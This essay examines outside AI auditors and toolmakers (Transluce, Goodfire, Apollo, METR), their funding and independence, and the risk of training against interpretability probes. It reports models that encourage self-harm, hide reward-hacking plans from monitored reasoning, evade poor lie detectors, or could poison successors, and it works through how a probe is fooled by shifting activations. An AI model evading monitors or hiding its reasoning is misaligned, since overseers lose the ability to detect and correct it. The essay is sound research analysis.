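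The usual way to derive a bound like this starts from three quantities. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the subject gives reply y, let q(y) be the probability that the proposal model writes it, and let s(y) be the judge's score, from 0 to 1. The investigator wants to know the subject's average score, S:

S = Σ p(y) s(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × s(y)

The second form is an average over the proposal model's replies, each weighted by how much more or less likely the subject is to give it. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

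log S ≥ average over q of [log s(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)].

The right-hand side is the bound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the proposal model chooses evenly among four dangerous replies, so q is 1/4 for each, and all four get the full score of 1. If the subject gives each reply once in 40,000 attempts, p is 1/40,000 and p/q is 1/10,000. The subject must then behave dangerously at least once in 10,000 attempts. The true rate may be higher, because the subject may give other dangerous replies that the proposal model never wrote. If the investigator rewords the prompt and each reply becomes twice as likely, the bound rises to one in 5,000. The investigator gets credit for this improvement, even though a hundred ordinary samples would probably have included no dangerous replies before or after the change.

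Although a high bound is informative, a low one may only mean that the proposal model is bad at guessing how the subject would misbehave. The calculation also needs p(y), the probability that the subject would produce text another model wrote, and developers of closed models rarely let outsiders compute this. Transluce used Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, all open-weight models. According to Transluce's profile on *3b1b Talent*, a jobs page run by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, the agents found previously unknown behaviours, including models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

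Transluce has since collected such behaviour on a larger scale. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) published more than 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models, grouped into over 1,300 patterns. One of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian, and another, Inkling, made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout. The researchers searched for such behaviours with a white-box method that gradually evolved prompts towards a behaviour and a black-box method that generated and tested prompts in bulk. They then sampled many replies to estimate how common each behaviour was. Some appeared in 1% of replies and others nearly every time.

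An automated search for faults in a model tends to find gaps in the rubric too. Transluce's early judge for self-harm, for example, wrongly flagged advice to put ice on the skin. To fix such mistakes, people labelled transcripts by hand, and a language model revised the rubric until the judge consistently agreed with their labels. The final judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six language models under study.

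WeirdChat also gives some support to the case for openness. Goodfire's work on the drink-driving neuron started from a prompt in its catalogue. If Transluce had sold its findings privately to the models' developers, a researcher at another organisation could not have followed them up.

### How often real users meet these behaviours

PRBO and WeirdChat both measure how a model responds to a prompt, but not how often people write such prompts. Schwettmann acknowledges this in her talk and suggests either measuring behaviour in real conversations or building realistic simulated users. The developers of the most popular models hold the records of real conversations with them.

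Transluce evaluated how chatbots treat people in mental distress, using information from real users' chats without seeing the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Transluce used them to make its simulated users more realistic. It then ran more than 50,000 conversations in which the simulated user had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured dozens of models on 14 behaviours.

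Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to explicitly encourage suicide or to reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been obvious. Some replies urged the user to seek support but also supplied the harmful material, so they would have passed a test that only checked for a crisis line.

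This study is close to what the founders wanted, which was for an outsider to compare rival developers' models on a subject of public concern and publish what it finds. It also shows how much a study of behaviour can depend on developers. Transluce needed their data to know what distressed users are like, and other researchers can't check the patterns against the original chats. OpenAI said the results showed "encouraging progress", so the study was not a very hard test of whether Transluce can publish findings a developer dislikes.

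### Tools that read activations

Transluce's early interface for neurons could help an amateur find a fault in a model. In a comment under Transluce's founding letter, a user described asking Llama how many r's are in "berry" and being told zero. The interface showed active groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama answered correctly. Steinhardt says in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* that the neuron descriptions behind the interface were at or slightly above human quality and were written by cheap models with 8 billion parameters.

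More recent work tries to get the explanation directly from the model. A chatbot will explain its own answer, but the explanation may have little to do with the calculation that produced the answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to give explanations that match the results of experiments on their activations. They fine-tuned a copy of a model on three kinds of question about the original.

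In the simplest test, the researchers gave the copy a feature from a sparse autoencoder and asked which texts activate it. Another test used the prompt "Paris is the capital of", which a model continues with "France". The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and the copy had to predict whether the answer would change and to what. The last test used multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the copy had to predict how the answer would change without the hint. This is a useful test because models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning.

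The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer the last two kinds of question about Qwen3-8B. They counted a prediction as correct only if it was right about both whether the answer changed and what it became.

| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Swapped activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

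Training clearly helped, and Qwen explained itself better than Llama explained it. Li and colleagues attribute this to "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself in a way that other models can't. But when models described the features of Llama 3.1 8B, the model itself scored 76 out of 100, Qwen scored 70, and the older Llama 3 8B scored 77. A Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 64, which rose to 74 after the researchers aligned its activations with those of Llama 3.1 8B. So the advantage seems to come from having similar activations, and a closely related model can have it too.

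The method also needs little training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure. Still, Li and colleagues advise against relying on such explanations alone when the stakes are high. They warn that fluent explanations could make people trust a model too much, and that a model that understands itself better might become better at deception.

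*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a different kind of assistant, made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts the subject model's activations into a short list of concepts, and the decoder learns to predict the text that comes next from this list alone. The text comes from ordinary web pages, so nobody has to label activations by hand. Researchers then train the decoder to answer questions about the subject model's behaviour. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the assistant could reveal a jailbreak and could also bring out secret hints that the model had failed to report.

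A person can read the list of concepts and see what information the decoder had. The Transluce essay *Scalable end-to-end interpretability* gives this as the main reason for wanting sparse features. Cammarata disputes the usual reason, that they untangle mixed neurons. If Transluce is right, a tool can be useful however that dispute is resolved, as long as it predicts behaviour and people can inspect its reasoning. But this evidence comes from small models, and using the assistant on a closed model would require the developer's cooperation.

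### Why most of the work turned to behaviour

In her talk, Schwettmann gives one reason for the emphasis on behaviour. She thinks of oversight as watching a whole system in use, and even a model that matched human preferences perfectly could fail once people connected it to other things. She cites Richard Cook, who studied accidents in complex systems, for the principle that operating without failure requires close contact with failure. On this view, somebody has to keep measuring how near a system is to failing, and most of the evidence comes from its behaviour.

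Access was probably as important. Outsiders normally get only text from closed models, so a public standard covering every frontier model would currently have to rely on text. Agents have also made text more informative, because their transcripts record hundreds of actions as well as an answer.

However, behavioural tests can miss what a model does not show in its output. Transluce's founding letter gave the example of searching for cases where features related to deception are active but the output shows no sign of it, a search that cannot be run on text alone. Transluce continues to work on interpretability. MATS's *Transluce*, a page for applicants to a research training programme, lists it among the organisation's current projects, along with behaviour elicitation and better judges for Docent.

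### What developers get for free

Developers can use public tools too. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* says users can compare a model's checkpoints and improve the software around an agent. In one demonstration, Transluce examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, which scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to 3Blue1Brown's page, Transluce used Docent to trace the drop to time limits. The newer model ran out of time on 49% of attempts, against 29% for the older one, and its instructions never mentioned a limit. This is good debugging, and a developer could do the same in private, ship a better agent and publish nothing. It would gain more than most outsiders because it has more transcripts and can change the model.

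Transluce can reply that better internal checks were part of the plan. A developer that uses Docent is at least using a method that others can examine, and fixing a fault is useful even if the developer doesn't disclose it. That is a fair answer for faults the developer wants to fix, but not for those it chooses to leave, because an open tool doesn't require its users to report results. Separately, Transluce worked on this problem with other evaluators and produced AEF-1, a standard for the access, transparency and independence that an outside evaluation needs.

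A reader of the founding letter raised another difficulty, that people will "Goodhart any metric you hand over". Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. A developer could train its next model on WeirdChat's prompts and remove those 1,300 patterns without making the model much better behaved in general. The reader thought an evaluator should run the test as a service instead, so it would know how many attempts a developer had made. This would protect the test, but the public would have to trust the evaluator. Investigator agents are a partial solution, because an evaluator can publish the method and still generate new prompts for each assessment.

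Transluce has not always followed the order in its founding letter. It tested OpenAI's o3 before that model's release in April 2025, six months after the letter. It also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the mental health evaluation, and when the results came out in August 2026, Axios reported that it still planned to release the tools by the end of the year. There are good reasons not to wait, since models change every few months and developers hold data that outsiders need. But readers of the study could not vet the tools until they were public, so they had to take more on trust than the founders intended.

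### Paying for it

The tools are free to use, so someone other than their users has to pay for them. In an appeal from about December 2025, Transluce set a target of $11 million for the year. Goodfire's largest funding round, two months later, raised $150 million. Transluce planned to spend about 60% of the $11 million on scaling up its research, including ten times as much computing, and another 15% on evaluating new models and urgent risks.

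Transluce's donors include the foundations Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, according to its *Our Purpose*. It also sought $2 million through Manifund, a site where people fund projects directly, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ethan Perez of Anthropic endorsed it there. By June 2026 Manifund showed five donations totalling $40,250. Manifund is only one of Transluce's funding sources, so little can be inferred from this total about its overall finances, but small donors evidently would not provide enough to fund a laboratory.

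AI safety has few large donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists about $554 million in donations for 2025, of which $400 million came from Coefficient Giving. The total was expected to grow considerably in 2026, with $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. A nonprofit that avoids depending on developers' fees may therefore depend on one or two foundations instead, and one of the largest new donors has ties to a developer.

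Staff are expensive as well. Grant Sanderson, who runs 3Blue1Brown, was struck that Transluce's team had chosen to audit from outside, because people who can train models on very rare rewards usually go to work for the developers. Transluce says it regularly competes with top AI companies for staff and wins.

The nonprofit plans to address its funding problem by earning more. At the time of the appeal, about 20% of its funding came from paid work, such as its contract with the EU's AI Office. It wants donations to help cover its costs until this revenue can sustain the business. After that, donations would pay for public work that customers would not fund.

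## The case that suppliers end up serving the developers

Transluce hopes to fund itself mainly through paid work, and Goodfire's investors presumably hope Goodfire will too. Critics think that an organisation in this position ends up doing what its customers want, whatever it set out to do. The fullest version of the argument is *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that lobbies lawmakers about the risk of human extinction from AI. The essay is about the assessors Apollo Research, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own. Much of it applies equally to toolmakers, who depend on the same few companies for access.

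### Few customers, and each can end access

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each decides whether and when an outsider gets access, and under what confidentiality terms. According to the essay, people inside assessors have told its author that they can't criticise a developer publicly without losing access. The essay doesn't name them, so readers can't check this, but a commenter who disliked most of the essay thought this criticism was much better than the rest. The essay also quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive said that nothing METR had done up to then amounted to "meaningful oversight", partly because it had signed confidentiality agreements and had no formal authorisation to alert anyone.

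A supplier that works unpaid can still depend on the developer for access. Transluce takes no fee for its six-week pilot at OpenAI, which it scheduled to start in early December 2026. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be negotiating for that access at about the same time as it finishes its report on OpenAI.

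Developers need outsiders much less than outsiders need them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and confirmed the fix in its own testing campaigns. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. A small company that threatened to stop work would have even less bargaining power than a government institute.

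### Customers pay for better products

Goodfire argued that developers would buy tools to fix ordinary faults and could then use them on dangerous ones. Critics expect demand from developers to draw suppliers away from safety work. Suppose Fenwick, the invented supplier, has time for one project for Halden, the invented developer. It could stop Halden's coding agent from making up links, a fault that annoys paying users. Or it could check whether the agent behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being watched, which no user has complained about. Halden will probably pay for the work on links. Fenwick can accept and remain committed to safety, but after several years of such choices its staff will mostly be experts in product faults.

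The essay calls Goodfire "a startup leveraging interpretability for capabilities", meaning that it uses interpretability to make models more powerful. A commenter replied that this was only part of what Goodfire does, though a larger part than the commenter would like. The author answered by quoting Goodfire's website, where the company talks of designing the next generation of AI systems, and recommended ignoring any good intentions expressed in such statements. That rule is too crude here because the same method can serve different purposes. Goodfire's study of preference data found examples that had taught a model to help with illegal guns, and a developer could use the same method to make a chatbot more popular. The commenter suggested judging a company by its research instead, which seems better, but outsiders can judge only the research that the company publishes.

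This makes Goodfire's current work at OpenAI hard to classify. Debugging a training run could mean finding signs of deception or just rescuing a stalled run. Mowshowitz thought the work looked like contracting, but a contractor can do useful safety work if the customer asks for it, so his remark is mainly about who chooses the task.

Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* describes a similar pressure on evaluations, listing "structural incentives favouring less helpful evals" among four threats to their role in AI policy. Apollo Research accepts one of the critics' premises, that detecting scheming is not core to building a product and doesn't set a developer apart from its competitors. Apollo argues that outside assessors can therefore pool the relevant expertise and spread their research across several developers. But the same fact gives developers a reason to spend little on such research.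 Apollo says the plan works only if outside assessment becomes normal practice rather than a one-off arrangement with a single cooperative developer.

### A developer can hire the staff or copy the method

If a supplier builds something developers badly want, one of them may try to buy the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information reports that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times and explored buying it for more than $5 billion. That was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

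Goodfire reportedly declined to sell because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. Its chief executive had argued for having one specialist carry lessons between rival developers. A sale would probably have ended that arrangement, because Anthropic would be unlikely to show its models to a subsidiary of OpenAI. The refusal is evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But any supplier whose investors might one day want to sell has a reason not to offend the most likely buyers.

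Developers can also hire individual staff from suppliers. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research and later worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter he wrote with Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang after OpenAI fired all three. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that criticising a developer can damage an assessor's career when the same people might work on either side. Commenters replied that some overlap is inevitable in a small field, and that financial regulators hire from Wall Street for the same reason. But an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI still has a reason to soften any criticism of it.

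The essay says less about copying, but suppliers publish many of their methods, and a developer's own team can apply these to models and data that the supplier never sees. Apollo Research concedes that developers have much more context and expertise for investigating their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly acquire. A supplier may therefore do the difficult early research and lose the customer once the method works. This is a success if the only goal is for developers to use better methods, but it also removes the outsider who could have told the public what the method found.

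### A known safety supplier lends its customer credibility

An outsider with a good reputation can help a developer just by being associated with it. The essay's author complains that assessors show off the developers they work with as "partners" and so "de facto help with their PR". The author also thinks people take assessors' silence about extinction as a sign that the situation isn't urgent.

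METR faced a version of this problem when people mistook its early work for an audit. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had run informal pilots and that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. METR had not claimed otherwise, so an outsider can evidently lend credibility without meaning to. OpenAI's 2026 pilot could cause similar confusion, because OpenAI describes it as work by four organisations "to independently evaluate" its models and safeguards, but one of the four is Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

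Sometimes the whole purpose of using an outside assessor is to give the developer credibility. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says outside assessors may be able to "validate critical safety claims". Apollo Research suggests that an assessor could examine sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, which would support the developer's claim without revealing secrets. This is fine if the assessor would have said so had the claim been false.

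How much an approval is worth depends on how often the assessor approves unsafe models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people think a model has an 80% chance of being safe, and that the assessor approves 95% of safe models. If it also approves 90% of unsafe ones, its approval should raise their estimate only to about 81%:

0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81

If the assessor approves only 30% of unsafe models, the estimate should rise to 93%. The public sees the same announcement in both cases and rarely knows which kind of assessor wrote it, so a lenient assessor can benefit from stricter assessors' reputation.

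### When publishing pays

All four arguments imply that a supplier loses something by publishing a finding its customer dislikes. Whether the loss outweighs the benefit depends largely on how many customers it has. Suppose that Fenwick earns $10 million a year and has found that Halden's agent lies about its tests. Publishing would raise the chance of losing Halden by 20 percentage points, but would also improve Fenwick's reputation by an amount worth $0.8 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

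If Halden is one of four equal customers, it pays $2.5 million a year. The expected loss is 20% of that, or $0.5 million, so Fenwick comes out $0.3 million ahead by publishing. If Halden provides 60% of Fenwick's revenue, the expected loss is 20% of $6 million, or $1.2 million, and Fenwick does better by not publishing. Fenwick breaks even on publishing when Halden provides 40% of its revenue.

This seems to support selling to many developers, but the other customers may react too. They might wonder what Fenwick would publish about them. Let s be Halden's share of revenue, and let q be the rise in the chance of losing each of the other customers. Then, in millions of dollars,

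expected loss = 10 × [0.20 × s + q × (1 − s)].

With four equal customers and q at 5 percentage points, the loss is $0.5 million from Halden plus $0.375 million from the other three.

| Fenwick's customers | Expected loss from publishing | Gain in reputation minus loss |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal customers; only Halden reacts | $0.5 million | +$0.3 million |
| Halden provides 60% of revenue; only Halden reacts | $1.2 million | −$0.4 million |
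| Four equal customers; the other three react slightly | $0.875 million | −$0.075 million |

So a small reaction from the other customers makes staying silent more profitable again. With that reaction, Fenwick breaks even on publishing if it has five equal customers and comes out ahead only if it has six or more. A supplier that sells only to frontier developers would struggle to find six of similar size. It would be safer with hospitals or banks among its customers, since they have less reason to mind criticism of an AI developer.

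The model includes only one year's revenue, but a lost customer may stay away for longer, and a reputation for honesty may also last. It also assumes that Fenwick already has the finding, though it is easier to avoid trouble by never looking for it. A supplier can choose a safer question at the start, and nobody outside will know which question it avoided.

It also assumes that Fenwick cares only about money. Its researchers may have joined because they worry about AI, and some might resign if Fenwick buried the result. But Korbak and colleagues wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns, according to the Associated Press. A supplier's staff might feel the same fear if their next job or their employer's next contract depended on a developer.

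The possibility of a leak makes silence less attractive. If there were a 10% chance that the finding would leak and cost Fenwick $1 million in reputational damage, silence would have an expected cost of $0.1 million. That would be enough to make publishing the better choice in the third case in the table. Legal duties could matter more than these sums, since a law might require Fenwick to report a dangerous fault, or a contract might forbid Fenwick from doing so.

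### What an outsider sees without a contract

The suppliers' best reply is that an outsider who refuses every contract sees little of what matters inside a frontier developer before a model is released. Outsiders can still learn a lot from open-weight models, as Transluce and Goodfire have.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model's final checkpoint shortly before release. The incident arose much earlier in development, so such testing could not have caught it. Apollo adds that a misaligned model used inside a company might try to poison its successor long before the public could use either. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where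 a model runs, and nobody can discover that by prompting the released version.

Outsiders with access have also published findings that are uncomfortable for developers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites METR's report that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up its model development, which led to calls for new regulation. This is evidence that access doesn't always keep outsiders quiet, but publishing a finding Anthropic had tried to suppress would be a harder test.

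The reply is convincing about access, but it doesn't show that outsiders should have to please the developer to get it. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* calls for laws that make developers prove their research is safe before they continue, and argues that voluntary assessments draw effort away from passing such laws. Several commenters thought the opposite. One pointed out that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act already calls for outside evaluation of the most serious risks. Others argued that lawmakers can more easily require assessments if organisations capable of doing them already exist.

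A law that guaranteed access would make an adverse report less risky for an assessor, provided the developer couldn't replace that assessor with a more lenient one. It would do less for a company that sells debugging software, because the developer could still cancel its subscription.

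## Does training with interpretability tools weaken them as a check?

A developer that has a probe for lying can use it to test a finished model, or it can reward the model during training for not triggering the probe. The second use is an example of training on internals, which means using interpretability tools' readings of a model to decide how to train it. A supplier may well earn more from this than from testing, since most customers would rather pay for a better model than for a report on its faults. Goodfire already advertises the idea in *Large Language Models*, a page for customers that lists "Internal representations used directly as training reward signals" among the company's findings. Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed two Goodfire staff, describes interpretability during training as part of the company's core bet.

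Critics fear that a model trained against a lie-detecting probe will keep lying in ways the probe can't detect. The model would then look honest to the customer, and others could no longer use the probe to check it. So people who agree that interpretability is useful can still disagree sharply about Goodfire. Developers can often use the same probe for both monitoring and training. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. A customer could use such a probe to monitor its agents, or subtract the probe's score from the reward in its next training run.

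### Intentional design

In a February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, sets out the company's plans for intentional design. He wants to predict what each training example would teach the model, split that lesson into parts people can understand, and keep only the parts they want it to learn.

His example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic but also makes it always talk like a pirate. To see this coming, Goodfire runs the text through the model and computes, for each token, the change g in the activations that would most improve the model's predictions. It then compares this change with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, its score is

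aᵢ = average over all tokens of fᵢ × (dᵢ · g).

A large positive score means the text would strengthen the feature. The pirate text would have strengthened features for arithmetic and pirate speech, but also unintended ones for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So".

Keeping only the arithmetic is harder. McGrath says that removing the pirate direction from the update fails, because the text still rewards pirate speech and training produces it through some other part of the model. He calls this fighting backpropagation, the procedure that computes the updates. He thinks a workable method has to change what the model gains from the unwanted behaviour. One example is inoculation prompting, which other researchers developed. If an exercise is easy to cheat on, the training prompt permits cheating. A model that cheats is then following its instructions, so the exercise doesn't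 teach it to ignore them.

McGrath eventually wants a language model, guided by written principles, to inspect every update and decide what to keep. In his essay, he says suitable algorithms exist but doesn't describe Goodfire's. He says in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with him and Balsam, that Goodfire withholds some of this work for commercial reasons and so that it can still drop a method that turns out to be dangerous. Both reasons are understandable, but withholding the work leaves critics to judge the approach largely by its first published demonstration, which was simpler and did not split updates.

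### The hallucination experiment

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, from making up facts. They had it respond to LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the claims in these answers and checked them with web searches. Repeating these checks throughout training would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts.

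One probe marks where each claim starts and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. When that probability is high enough, the software opens a separate context and asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes then judge the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. During training, the reward was

r = legibility × relevance × probe score,

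where an unchanged copy of Gemma judged the first two qualities by reading the text. The researchers also pushed the model towards a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions, because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it. They estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 of 360 training steps cost about $3,800, while Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

The probes are also useful at run time. In the best-performing version, Gemma writes 32 possible responses to each suspect claim, a majority vote decides whether to correct or retract the claim, and the software inserts the response with the highest probe score into the answer. With 256 responses to choose from, selecting by probe score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than having Gemma grade its own text. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about its mistakes that it can't express when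 asked.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% on prompts kept out of training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account of the work, breaks this figure down. Only 10 points came from the model hallucinating less on its own. Another 35 came because corrections inserted into the answer stopped the model from building on its errors and perhaps made it more careful afterwards. The remaining 13 or so came from the corrections themselves.

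The original Gemma had monitoring and inserted corrections but no extra training, and it did about as well as a version of the trained model that reduced hallucinations by 31%. So roughly half of the improvement probably needed no training on internals. Goodfire's customer page gives the impression that the training produced all of it.

The monitor also caught only 56% of the false claims, though 85% of the claims it flagged were false. Of the false claims it caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. Repeated interventions occasionally turned an answer into nonsense.

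The training itself seems to have done little damage. The trained model's answers contained an average of 63.4 claims, against 63.6 before training, so it had not simply learned to avoid making claims. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, although the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by two points.

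### Why the reward came from a frozen copy

During training, the reward probes did not read the model that was learning. They read a frozen copy of the original Gemma while it processed the text the learning model had written. To see why this matters, consider the simple probe that classifies a sentence as false if w·h + b is positive. Suppose training adjusted the learning model's parameters directly to lower that sum. The quickest way to do this is to subtract a little of w from the activations:

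w·(h − cw) + b = w·h + b − c‖w‖².

If the sum starts at 3 and ‖w‖² is 10 (both invented numbers), c = 0.4 reduces the sum to −1, so the probe classifies the false sentence as true. Later layers can adapt to the small shift and still produce the same sentence. McGrath calls training through the probe this way an "extremely bad idea".

With a frozen copy, the learning model can affect h only through the words it writes, and it receives a single reward number for each attempt, so it gains nothing by disguising its own activations. It could still learn to write text that misleads the copy, so a frozen probe does not protect against ordinary reward hacking. But Prasad and colleagues found that writing better corrections was apparently easier than fooling the probe.

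They then ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were almost the same as with the frozen copy, so the probes still worked on a model trained with their scores. This is the most encouraging result for Goodfire's side, though it comes from a single training run. The probes that find suspect claims also kept working, but this is weaker evidence because they were never part of the reward.

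McGrath says the model became incoherent when training went on too long, and that his colleagues stopped before they saw any sign of it evading the probes. He also says they could check the results against Gemini, and that Gemma was very unlikely to have learned to predict what a stronger model would find on the web. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so any consistent mistake it made would have affected both training and evaluation. The researchers audited its judgements by hand to reduce this risk, and concede that more training might eventually defeat the frozen copy.

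Hallucination is convenient to study because someone can look up the answer. Deception about a model's own intentions usually can't be checked this way, and that is where a developer would most need a probe that still works. Balsam says he would not currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive.

### Keeping a test out of training

In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, Benson (2026) asked members of the forum LessWrong on 6 February whether Goodfire was managing the risks properly. Benson thought intentional design looked like "The Most Forbidden Technique", Mowshowitz's name for training against the tools that people use to understand a model. The argument is that enough pressure on any such tool eventually makes it useless.

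Much of this worry comes from an OpenAI experiment that the interviewer describes in The Cognitive Revolution. Researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed plans to reward hack. The model hacked less at first, but with more training the hacking returned and the plans no longer appeared in the reasoning. The researchers had lost their easiest way of detecting the hacking.

Benson recognised that choosing among the parts of an update is different from penalising "bad thoughts", and wondered whether the difference mattered. The commenter JBlack replied that it would matter only if people could correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the training pressure would shift to the parts they did not understand. That condition is too strict, since a method can work without a complete explanation if the easiest way for the model to improve is the one people want. But JBlack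 is right that failures are most likely in the parts people do not understand, and McGrath's own account of the pirate example describes one.

Steven Byrnes had no opinion on Goodfire, but he thought some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards could be very helpful. He gave the example of people feeling compassion for a distant friend because they believe the friend is suffering. Something in the brain seems to turn that internal belief into a reward, and this doesn't wear off with age. Byrnes wanted a theory that would distinguish the good ways of making this connection from the terrible ones.

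Suppose that 20 of 100 models lie and that a probe catches 18 of them with no false alarms. Suppose also that when the developer trains all 100 against the probe, ten of the liars become honest and the other ten learn to evade it. The developer could then test the models with a different tool, which in the good case would catch eight of those ten.

| What the developer does | Models that pass | Liars among them |
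|---|---|---|
| Only tests with the probe | 82 | 2 |
| Trains against the probe | 100 | 10 |
| Trains against the probe, then tests with a tool that still works | 92 | 2 |
| Trains against the probe, then tests with a tool that fails on the same models | 100 | 10 |

Training against the probe halves the number of models that lie, but the developer can no longer tell which ones do. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether another tool can still identify them.

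McGrath proposes this division in his essay. Tools used in training must use little compute because they run at every step, while a developer tests a model thoroughly only once before release and can use slower methods. He would train with sparse autoencoders and similar tools, and test with AI agents that investigate a model at length or with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He admits that interpretability tools may rest on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, which would limit how independent the test could be. He also calls the proposal hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before use on a frontier model.

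McGrath was more definite in the interview, where he said he does not want to disrupt Anthropic's plan to use interpretability as a test. Before using intentional design on a frontier model, he would want evidence from auditing games, in which investigators try to find a fault deliberately hidden in a model. The investigators would have to do at least as well on models trained with the new methods as on models trained without them.

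Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He has worked on such methods and commented on McGrath's essay before publication, so he is not a neutral observer. He points out that all training applies pressure to an imperfect measure of what people want, and sees no reason in principle to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. He adds that internals may be the best place to specify some goals, such as making a model behave well for the right reasons and not because it has noticed a test. He also doubts that interpretability is yet good enough as a test to justify giving up these methods to protect it, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

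One commenter answered that internals are special because they are the last thing investigators can check. If training on behaviour hides a fault, investigators can turn to the written reasoning and then to the activations, but a developer who trains on activations has no further check. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many different tools, and that an activation oracle might still work when a probe fails. This seems a good reason to test whether other tools still work, but not yet to assume that they do.

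Nanda does worry about one variant, in which the developer trains a new probe every hundred steps or so to replace the one the model has learned to evade. A commenter objected that if one new probe can find the information, later ones probably can too. Nanda thought repeated replacement would push the model towards representations that no probe can read, whereas if the model were trained against one frozen probe, researchers could probably still build another that works.

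### Results from other detectors

The detector's accuracy seems to make a large difference. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) describes work at the research organisation FAR.AI with 65,000 synthetic conversations. Training with accurate lie detectors produced overwhelmingly honest models, but with poor detectors more than 80% of responses became deceptive. A model can apparently learn to evade a poor detector more easily than it can learn to be honest.

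McGrath says a FAR.AI study published a few days after Goodfire's reached similar conclusions about accuracy and confirmed that training through a probe quickly ruins the probe. Balsam acknowledges that the study also found several setups in which models learned to hide what they were doing. He claims only that this does not always happen, a much weaker claim than critics would need before a frontier developer adopted the method.

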